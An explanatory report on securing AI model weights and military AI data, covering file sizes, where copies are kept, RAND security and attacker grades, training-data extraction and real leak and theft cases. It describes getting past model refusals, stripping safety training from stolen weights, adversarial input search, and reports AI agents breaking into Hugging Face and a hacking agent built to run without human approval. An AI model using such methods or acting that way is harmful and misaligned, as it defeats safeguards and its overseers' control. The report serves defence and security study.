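# Protecting AI model weights and military data from theft and tampering

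## What are model weights and military AI data, and where are they kept?

The AI models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are stored as very large files of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's permission, so developers have good reason to guard the file closely. Armed forces also have to guard the data they use to train AI models, the documents the models search, and the questions their staff type in.

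The US military is acquiring a great deal of both model weights and military AI data. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. The portal serves a workforce of three million soldiers and civilians (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Other agreements, described below, bring commercial models onto classified networks.

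### What the numbers do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose report on securing weights supplies much of this field's vocabulary, estimates that there are about four tokens to every three words. To produce text, a computer turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Using a finished model in this way is called inference. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's description of the model it released in July 2026, lists 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

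Training is the process that sets the weights. They start out as more or less random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that really came next, and measures the error, L. It then works out, for each weight w, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly (the gradient, ∂L/∂w), and nudges the weight the other way:

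w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After training on trillions of tokens, the model predicts well, and the knowledge behind its predictions is spread across the whole file in a form that nobody can read like a document.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. An air force might fine-tune a general image model on its own drone footage. The result is a new set of weights, or sometimes a small add-on file that works only with the original weights.

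A thief also needs to know the architecture, meaning how the numbers fit together into layers. RAND considers the architecture much harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, many employees need it for their work, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. This is one reason RAND concentrates on the weights.

### How big is the file?

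A model with N weights, each stored in b bits, takes up N × b / 8 bytes. One trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each therefore take up 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or two terabytes. Some public models are this large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), for example, has one trillion parameters, a more general word for weights.

Developers can use more or fewer than two bytes per weight. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft publication of the US standards institute NIST, describe a shift in AI data centres from the high-precision numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit formats and, increasingly, 8-bit ones, which save memory, time and power. Some developers use only four bits per weight.

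| Bits per weight | One trillion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |

The right-hand column shows Kimi K3, whose size can be checked against its published files. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, far below the 5.6 that two bytes per weight would require. The files are smaller because they use a four-bit format called MXFP4, which hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) lists among the model's specifications. Their actual size works out to about 4.5 bits per weight. The extra half bit probably comes from scaling factors that such formats store alongside the weights, and from parts of the model that the developer left at higher precision.

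A parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much data a thief would have to move. RAND advises defenders to assume four bits per weight even where the owner runs the model at full precision, because a thief could copy a lower-precision version that still performs decently. Kimi K3 would fit on a single two-terabyte consumer drive. That is still a lot of data compared with ordinary office network traffic, and RAND counts the large size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent.

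### Where the copies are

RAND distinguishes five environments where a developer has to protect a model. They follow the stages of the model's life fairly closely, and each holds copies of it.

During training, the weights change with every step and are held in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the training software frequently saves a checkpoint, a copy from which the run can resume. A long run can therefore leave a series of nearly finished models in storage. Some companies also spread one run over several sites. Microsoft links its data centres with dedicated long-distance fibre-optic cables for this purpose, so an attacker could target the cables as well as the buildings.

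In the research environment, staff fine-tune the trained model, test it and study its inner workings. Much of the popular software for this work needs full access to the weights, according to RAND, and researchers like to have a copy on their own server. RAND grades defences from SL1, the weakest, to SL5. Its SL2 benchmark allows untracked copies on the internal network, as long as each is stored according to the rules. From SL3 upwards, employees cannot make extra copies on their own initiative.

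In internal deployment, the developer's own organisation uses the model. In public API deployment, customers use it through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Some APIs also return the model's probabilities for each token or let customers order a fine-tuned version. Customers never receive the weights, but the weights must be on machines that answer requests from the internet at all hours, usually on many machines at once. RAND notes that this limits how far a commercial developer can isolate the weights.

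On-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own, is the environment that matters most for defence. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model on its own GPUs. GPUs can only run a model if they can access its weights, so the laboratory presumably holds a copy of o3's weights, which are a commercial secret. The security of that copy would then depend on the laboratory's guards and procedures as much as on OpenAI's.

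In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to bring advanced AI onto classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's grades for the sensitivity of data in a computing environment.

Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 fall outside this scheme because their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. A closed model, however, is only as secure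 as its least protected copy, so a thief could steal the weights from a forgotten research server even if the developer guards its other copies well.

### Why a running model cannot stay encrypted

Encryption turns a file into random-looking bits that only someone with the key can turn back into the original. It works for weights stored on a disk or sent over a network, and RAND calls for it in both cases even at SL1, its lowest security level.

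During inference, however, some component must decrypt weights protected by ordinary encryption before the chip can multiply by them. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the incoming number is 6, so the chip has to compute 3. Encryption replaces the 0.5 with a bit pattern that bears no usable relation to it. Multiplying 6 by that pattern gives a meaningless result, which no key can repair afterwards.

A readable copy of the weights stays in memory for as long as a service is running, which for a public service means day and night. Guo and Tomlinson explain that accelerators must often reload the model's parameters from fast memory packaged with the chip to produce a single output token. Confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware that keeps it unreadable to the rest of the machine and its operator, confines the readable copy to a smaller space. According to RAND, the code inside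 the protected hardware still decrypts the weights, runs inference and releases only the answer.

Whatever the user supplies must also be readable somewhere in the machine, because a model cannot, for example, summarise an intelligence report that is still encrypted.

### What military AI data includes

"Military data" is a loose term. For the purposes of AI security it covers at least six kinds of material:

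- Labelled imagery and sensor recordings: satellite photographs, drone video, radar and sonar tracks on which analysts have marked what each object is. The labels show an adversary what those analysts can recognise and, by their absence, perhaps what they miss.
- Intelligence reports, which may serve as training text or as material for a model to search. A report can give away its source even where its conclusions are unremarkable.
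- Personnel and logistics records. One leave form or fuel order is dull. A few million of them may show who serves where and which units are short of parts.
- Fine-tuned models. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to prove that a model has not memorised sensitive information from its training. A military model built on a public open-weight one may thus need as much protection as the files that went into it, although anyone can download the original.
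- Document stores that a model searches. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. To make this possible, it first converts the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and puts these in a database of their own. The store therefore holds the material in a second form beside the originals.
- Logs of users' questions and the model's answers, which operators often have to keep for security and audit.

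The logs are easy to overlook, and they grow quickly. OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil within five months and had sent it tens of millions of prompts. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the number of users had reached 1.7 million by July 2026. A month of questions from a headquarters could show an outsider what it is planning and what it does not know, even though a single question about a spare part would reveal little.

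US rules sort this material by sensitivity. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that its holders must still protect by rule, such as many technical documents at defence contractors. Information is classified Secret if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave". Compartments divide classified information further, by source or programme, and a person needs separate approval for each. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with clearance must also need the information for a task to get access to it.

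Classification labels are easier to apply to documents than to models. A clerk can mark each page of a document, but the weights of a model fine-tuned on pages from several compartments have no separate parts that correspond to those pages. The cautious approach is to handle the whole model at the level of its most sensitive source.

### Theft, tampering and loss of access

Security specialists try to protect three properties of data. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read or copy it. Integrity means nobody has altered it without authorisation. Availability means authorised users can access it when they need it.

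Stealing weights breaches confidentiality. The owner still has a working copy and may see no sign of the theft. Tampering breaches integrity. An attacker can change a target-recognition model's training images or its finished weights without stealing anything. An attacker who floods the servers with requests until they stop responding damages availability, and may learn no secrets.

Theft and tampering require different defences. A cap on outgoing data may slow a thief, but it does nothing against someone who sends altered data in. Comparing a weight file with a trusted fingerprint of the original reveals later changes, but not bad training data that shaped the original. RAND's report covers only the confidentiality of weights, so even a developer that met its highest grade would not have shown that its models were free of tampering. Guo and Tomlinson list model theft, data poisoning and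 denial of service as threats to the same data centre. They add that integrity can also fail without an attacker, when defective chips miscalculate without reporting an error.

The three properties also conflict with one another. A spare copy of a model at a second site keeps the service running if the first site fails, but it also gives a thief a second target. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, which puts secrecy first, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. A company can probably tolerate the resulting outage, but a military headquarters that relies on the model may not be able to in the middle of an operation.

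## Why would anyone steal them, and what could a thief do with them?

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run, and RAND bases its case for guarding weights on this difference. A rival would need computing power, data and research know-how to train a comparable model, while a thief who copies the weights gets the product of all three without the expense. For the 2023 generation of models, RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture and enough hardware for inference. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

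Training runs have grown since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as many. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. Hardware has become cheaper per operation, so the cost of training has probably grown less than the number of operations.

Running a model has become cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Even on Opus, that is less than a tenth of a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would pay for chips and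 electricity instead, and would probably run the model less efficiently than its developer.

The price of a final training run also leaves out much of what a developer spends. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. RAND's definition of a standard operation by a leading state-backed hacking group allows a budget of up to $10 million. At these prices, stealing a model would cost a state much less than developing one.

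### What a thief could do with a working copy

A thief could run a stolen model on their own machines, where its developer couldn't see how it was used. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, which CBS News says it could do partly because Claude runs on a system Anthropic oversees.

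Criminals already try to avoid this kind of oversight. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people looking for exposed models or trying out stolen access keys. One group sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking agent. According to Symantec, such groups use strangers' models to avoid paying, stay anonymous and escape account bans.

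Underground sellers also offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. The developer can still cut off these buyers because they don't have the weights, but it could not cut off someone who had a copy of the file.

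A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, and AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Other protections, such as monitoring and separate programs that screen questions and answers, run on the developer's servers and do not come with the weights.

Some people want a model without refusals for legitimate reasons. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified their work as an attack (CBS News). A military cyber unit would have similar reasons to want an unrestricted model, whether or not it would steal one.

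Someone with the weights can also search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The method used to calculate the training gradient ∂L/∂w can also calculate ∂L/∂x, which measures how the error changes when the input x changes slightly. A thief can use this to look for inputs that the model will get wrong. An outsider who can only send questions has to rely much more on trial and error. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) needed 258 attempts through public interfaces to get past the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one experiment, and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A thief could make millions of attempts on a private copy without the owner seeing any of them. Whatever worked on the copy would probably work on the original too, until the owner changed it.

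Finally, a stolen model could speed up the thief's own AI research. It could write code, help run experiments, serve as the starting point for fine-tuning, or produce training examples for another model (distillation, covered in a later section). The most valuable target would probably be a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. Rivals cannot buy access to such a model, and if it makes the developer's researchers much faster, it could do the same for the thief's.

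Selling access to the public looks like a poor use of stolen weights, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs per user, and could probably recognise its own model. A thief might do better selling them privately to another government. An activist might publish the weights on principle, and nobody could take them back once they were public.

### Reading training data back out of the weights

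Weights can also contain pieces of the text that went into them. A model memorises a passage when training has made that exact sequence of words unusually probable. For a continuation of ℓ tokens, y₁ to y_ℓ, after a prompt p, the probability is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token compound quickly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is already a good guess, it will produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If it gives each one 0.99, it will produce the passage 60% of the time. Each time a passage comes up in training, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make its tokens more probable.

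Ahmed and colleagues tested how much text they could recover from four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages. In their best-known example, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers got past its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

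These are the most successful runs. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of its experiments recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also an easy case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which more memorised text could be extracted from larger models and from models whose training data contained more repetition.

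*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that an open language model called Comma reproduced training passages far more often when they were repeated many times in the training data. Comma correctly continued a passage for 50 tokens 0.9% of the time if the passage occurred once, 1.1% if it occurred two to nine times, and 48.5% if it occurred ten times or more. The last group contained only 26 passages, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a second model gave almost the same result.

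If military models behave similarly, a thief would be unlikely to recover an intelligence report that appeared once in the training data. The risk would be greater for text that staff copy from file to file, such as standing orders, distribution lists and the equipment descriptions at the top of every maintenance form.

The thief would also have trouble telling a real secret from a plausible guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it got the next ten tokens exactly right. It succeeded on 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also on 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen, because they were predictable. About a quarter of the apparent hits were therefore not evidence of memorisation.

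Having the weights helps with this problem, because whoever has them can calculate the exact probability the model gives any passage. Cooper and colleagues found that for some books, a 50-token passage with a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ could still count as memorised, since the model gave comparable unseen text even lower probabilities. Nobody would get the model to produce such a passage by asking. But an intelligence service that already had a document it suspected was in the training data, and enough similar documents for comparison, might be able to confirm that the model's owner had trained on it.

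The thief could also train the model further on new data. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), this fine-tuning can make a model output material that it memorised earlier and would normally withhold. Researchers recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT this way.

### What a military model gives away

A general chatbot is valuable to a thief mainly for what it can do, but an adversary could also learn a good deal about the owner of a stolen targeting or surveillance model. The points below are inferences from how these models work, because armed forces do not publish the damage these thefts cause.

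A thief who stole a navy's image model for finding ships in satellite pictures could guess at the navy's sensors and worries from the model's first and last layers. The first layer accepts a fixed number of channels. Three would suggest ordinary colour images, while eight would suggest a sensor that also records infrared or other bands. The last layer typically has one output for each category of ship. If the model distinguishes twelve types of landing craft but lumps all tankers together, the thief can guess that the navy is more worried about landing craft.

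The thief can then test the model on pictures of its own ships, whose positions it knows. If the model finds 95 out of 100 ships in clear weather but only 40 in haze, the thief knows to sail in haze. The thief can also test camouflage on the stolen copy without showing the design to a real satellite.

The training data would reveal more than the model would. Each satellite image normally comes with a time, a place and a viewing angle. Thousands of them would show which harbours the satellites photograph most often, which areas they rarely photograph and how detailed their images really are. For a system that tracks people, the most sensitive file might be the list of faces or phones it searches for. A foreign intelligence service could check the list for its own agents and learn which of them had not been noticed.

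A thief cannot always exploit these discoveries. An operator may combine several sensors with human analysts, who can catch what one model misses. The owner can also retrain the model if it learns of the theft. But the owner cannot easily replace a satellite, so knowledge of a sensor's weaknesses may be useful for years.

### Why steal what will soon be free?

The best argument against worrying about theft is that similar models soon become available to everyone. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six months under a stricter test that requires the open-weight model to score higher outright.

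Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, and Epoch cannot score a model that has too few public results.

Open-weight models also trail closed ones in hacking ability, where misuse is a particular concern. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. The lag was closer to seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed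 American models. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

For most criminals, stealing a frontier model would hardly be worth the effort, because they can download a capable one. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

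The argument is weaker when the thief is a state. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. A state that stole a model on its release day would not have to wait. The lag may also grow. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

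A military model contains information about its owner that an adversary can't get from a free model. The adversary can download a better image model every few months, but will learn nothing from it about another navy's satellites.

A second objection is that a stolen model ages quickly, since the thief gets one version while the developer builds better ones. OpenAI's o3, which Los Alamos moved onto a classified network in 2025, now scores 147 on Epoch's index, against 152 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6, although the margins of error overlap. A thief who wanted a capable general model would have little reason to steal o3 today. But if the laboratories had fine-tuned it on their own work, those changes could still be worth stealing. Knowing how a model fails also remains useful for as long as its owner keeps using it, which in an armed force could be a long time.

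The thief may also lack the hardware to run the model. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, and more to run comfortably. Many companies and universities, and most states, could manage that. Testing camouflage or looking for memorised documents may need only one copy, but running thousands of copies to speed up a national research programme would require a large data centre. A shortage of hardware therefore does more to limit the scale of a thief's work than to make the theft useless.

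Some groups also hijack the hardware they need to run models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that criminals and state-linked hackers had broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there, according to LB.ua. One case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. A frontier model would be harder to hide on someone else's servers than a small one, because it needs many accelerators at once.

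### The know-how behind the weights

A thief who steals only the weights learns the model's architecture and some of the developer's innovations, but not the full recipe for training the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include ways to clean training data, fine-tune a model, or make a finished model run faster.

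Such insights can save a developer a great deal of computing power. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing power for the same result.

A stolen model loses much of its value once a better one is freely available, but a stolen insight can improve each new model the thief trains until someone finds a better method or the idea becomes common knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements to train a model to give more helpful answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve every language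 model it trained afterwards.

A stolen training method is less useful than stolen weights to a thief with few chips, because using the method requires the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. A thief without these could still sell the method to someone who has them.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmarks call for weights to be kept on servers rather than laptops. Researchers cannot confine ideas in the same way, because they are in their code, documents, messages and heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between the value of an insight and the difficulty of stealing it. Experts at their workshop pointed out that even the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

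The team identified 44 attack vectors that could expose insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are new.

| Category | Number of vectors | New for insights |
|---|---:|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | – |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | – |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | – |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | – |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Poisoned training data that prepares insights for theft |
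| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 7 | Former employees; drawing out information in conversation |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance from outside and inside the organisation |
| Unauthorised physical access | 9 | Looking over someone's shoulder |
| Supply-chain attacks | 4 | – |

Twenty specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and software security took part in the study. They thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and indiscreet former employees. They worried most about human intelligence gathering. These ratings are expert opinions and do not show how often each kind of attack happens. The study also does not estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do.

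It mainly recommends dividing up knowledge so that as few people as possible know the whole of a valuable method. This makes research harder, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. At the highest security level, work on the most sensitive insights would take place only at approved sites, and staff would face travel restrictions and might live on site. Most of the experts agreed that security was needed and that strong measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the cost for a particular organisation.

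## Who are the attackers, and what has been stolen so far?

How much security a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same grades to the theft of research insights.

| Grade | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---:|---|
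| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days | up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; better hackers trying targets at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
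| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) matches typical crimes to the three lowest grades, OC1 to OC3. An OC1 attacker might be an amateur who emails a company, posing as its boss or a supplier, to ask for a payment. At OC2, one to three people might buy stolen passwords and use them to take data. An OC3 group might be a ransomware gang of about ten people that locks victims' files and collects an average ransom of around $100,000. A typical OC4 operation would be an intelligence agency breaking into a foreign company's network. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, was probably an OC5 operation.

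The grades describe operations rather than organisations, so a skilled gang that sends the same attack to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. A state capable of OC5 operations will save them for its most important targets, but RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The budgets cover only the operation itself. Ten million dollars divided among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would pay their wages and little else. The state already has the tools, the wiretaps and the legal cover. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch, because a state that already has one can reuse it on the next target for much less.

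### What the scale leaves out

RAND acknowledges that its single scale simplifies differences among attackers in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates money from infrastructure, because infrastructure is what attackers already control and money determines what else they can get. The paper's top tier for money includes the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and it puts the cost of the sect's 1995 sarin attack at $69 million. That is almost seven times the budget of an OC4 operation, but Aum had no state to intercept communications for it or protect its members from the law.

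Insiders fit the scale worst, because a senior researcher with a grudge may have no hacking skills and no budget, only permission to use the weights. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with the criminal gangs because defending against them takes about as much investment. But the two sets of defences overlap only partly, so a company could keep out every ransomware group and still lose its weights to an employee.

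AI is also making headcount a poorer measure of an attacker's strength. Symantec's decoy captured the instructions of a hacking agent that was supposed to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, according to Help Net Security. AISI has found that AI models succeed at more hacking tasks when they can use more tokens. An attacker with money but few skilled people can therefore buy some of the missing skill.

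Persistence matters too. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed with each kind of attack, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a failure may alert the defender or teach the attacker something.

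The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own country's intelligence services if they were willing to use state power against it.

### What the attackers want

A state that is behind in AI could steal weights to catch up. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. A state can get some of these benefits without a break-in. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that foreign rivals could speed up their AI development through distillation, and that hackers linked to those states could then use the results against the United States.

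Several states have large hacking forces. RAND cites a statement by then FBI director Christopher Wray implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10–20% of its military budget. The United States is also an attacker. Its spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a 2013 Washington Post report. All these figures come from officials or the press, and outsiders can't easily check them.

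Criminals mostly want money. They can demand a ransom, sell their access to other criminals or use the victim's computers for their own purposes. The developer of a frontier model might pay a large ransom to keep a stolen copy off the internet. But a gang would first have to copy a very large file out of a well-funded company, and it can earn its usual ransom from a business with weaker defences.

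Competitors want to save on research. They may want know-how more than weights, because a company could pass off a stolen training method or data-centre design as its own work more easily than a whole model.

Insiders have the most varied motives of any attackers. Some act for an outside party that has bribed them, extorted them or placed them in a job at the target company, all of which RAND lists as attack vectors. Others want a better job, have a grudge or believe that models should be public. Checking staff for ties to foreign governments would miss many of them.

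### Leaks and thefts from AI companies

As far as is known, nobody broke into a developer's servers in either of the two best-known leaks of weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the web forum 4chan, where anyone could use it to download them. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who had got the files from one, but their identity never became public.

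In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other users noticed how well it performed and suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it did and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The attribution is fairly reliable because it came from the company, although Mensch did not name the employee.

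In 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, notes that the hacker reportedly obtained private information about OpenAI's technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI had told its staff. The newspaper reported that the hacker read employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

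Much more is known about Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, because his case went to trial. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets listed in the case do not include model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at the trial put the number of files at more than 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that an indictment alleged more than 1,000.

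While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, which had offered to make him its chief technology officer. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. Prosecutors said that Ding had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. His last upload had been more than seven months earlier, and Google had apparently not noticed what he had taken.

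In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of China. The judge, Vince Chhabria, later threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August. He ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding, during the period of the uploads, knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

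Chhabria was harsher at the sentencing on 1 September, calling the theft systematic and brazen. He gave Ding one day less than twelve months in prison, above the usual range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The court was sure who took the files, but even after an 11-day trial, prosecutors could not prove that he meant to help a foreign government. Attributing an anonymous intrusion to a state is likely to be harder.

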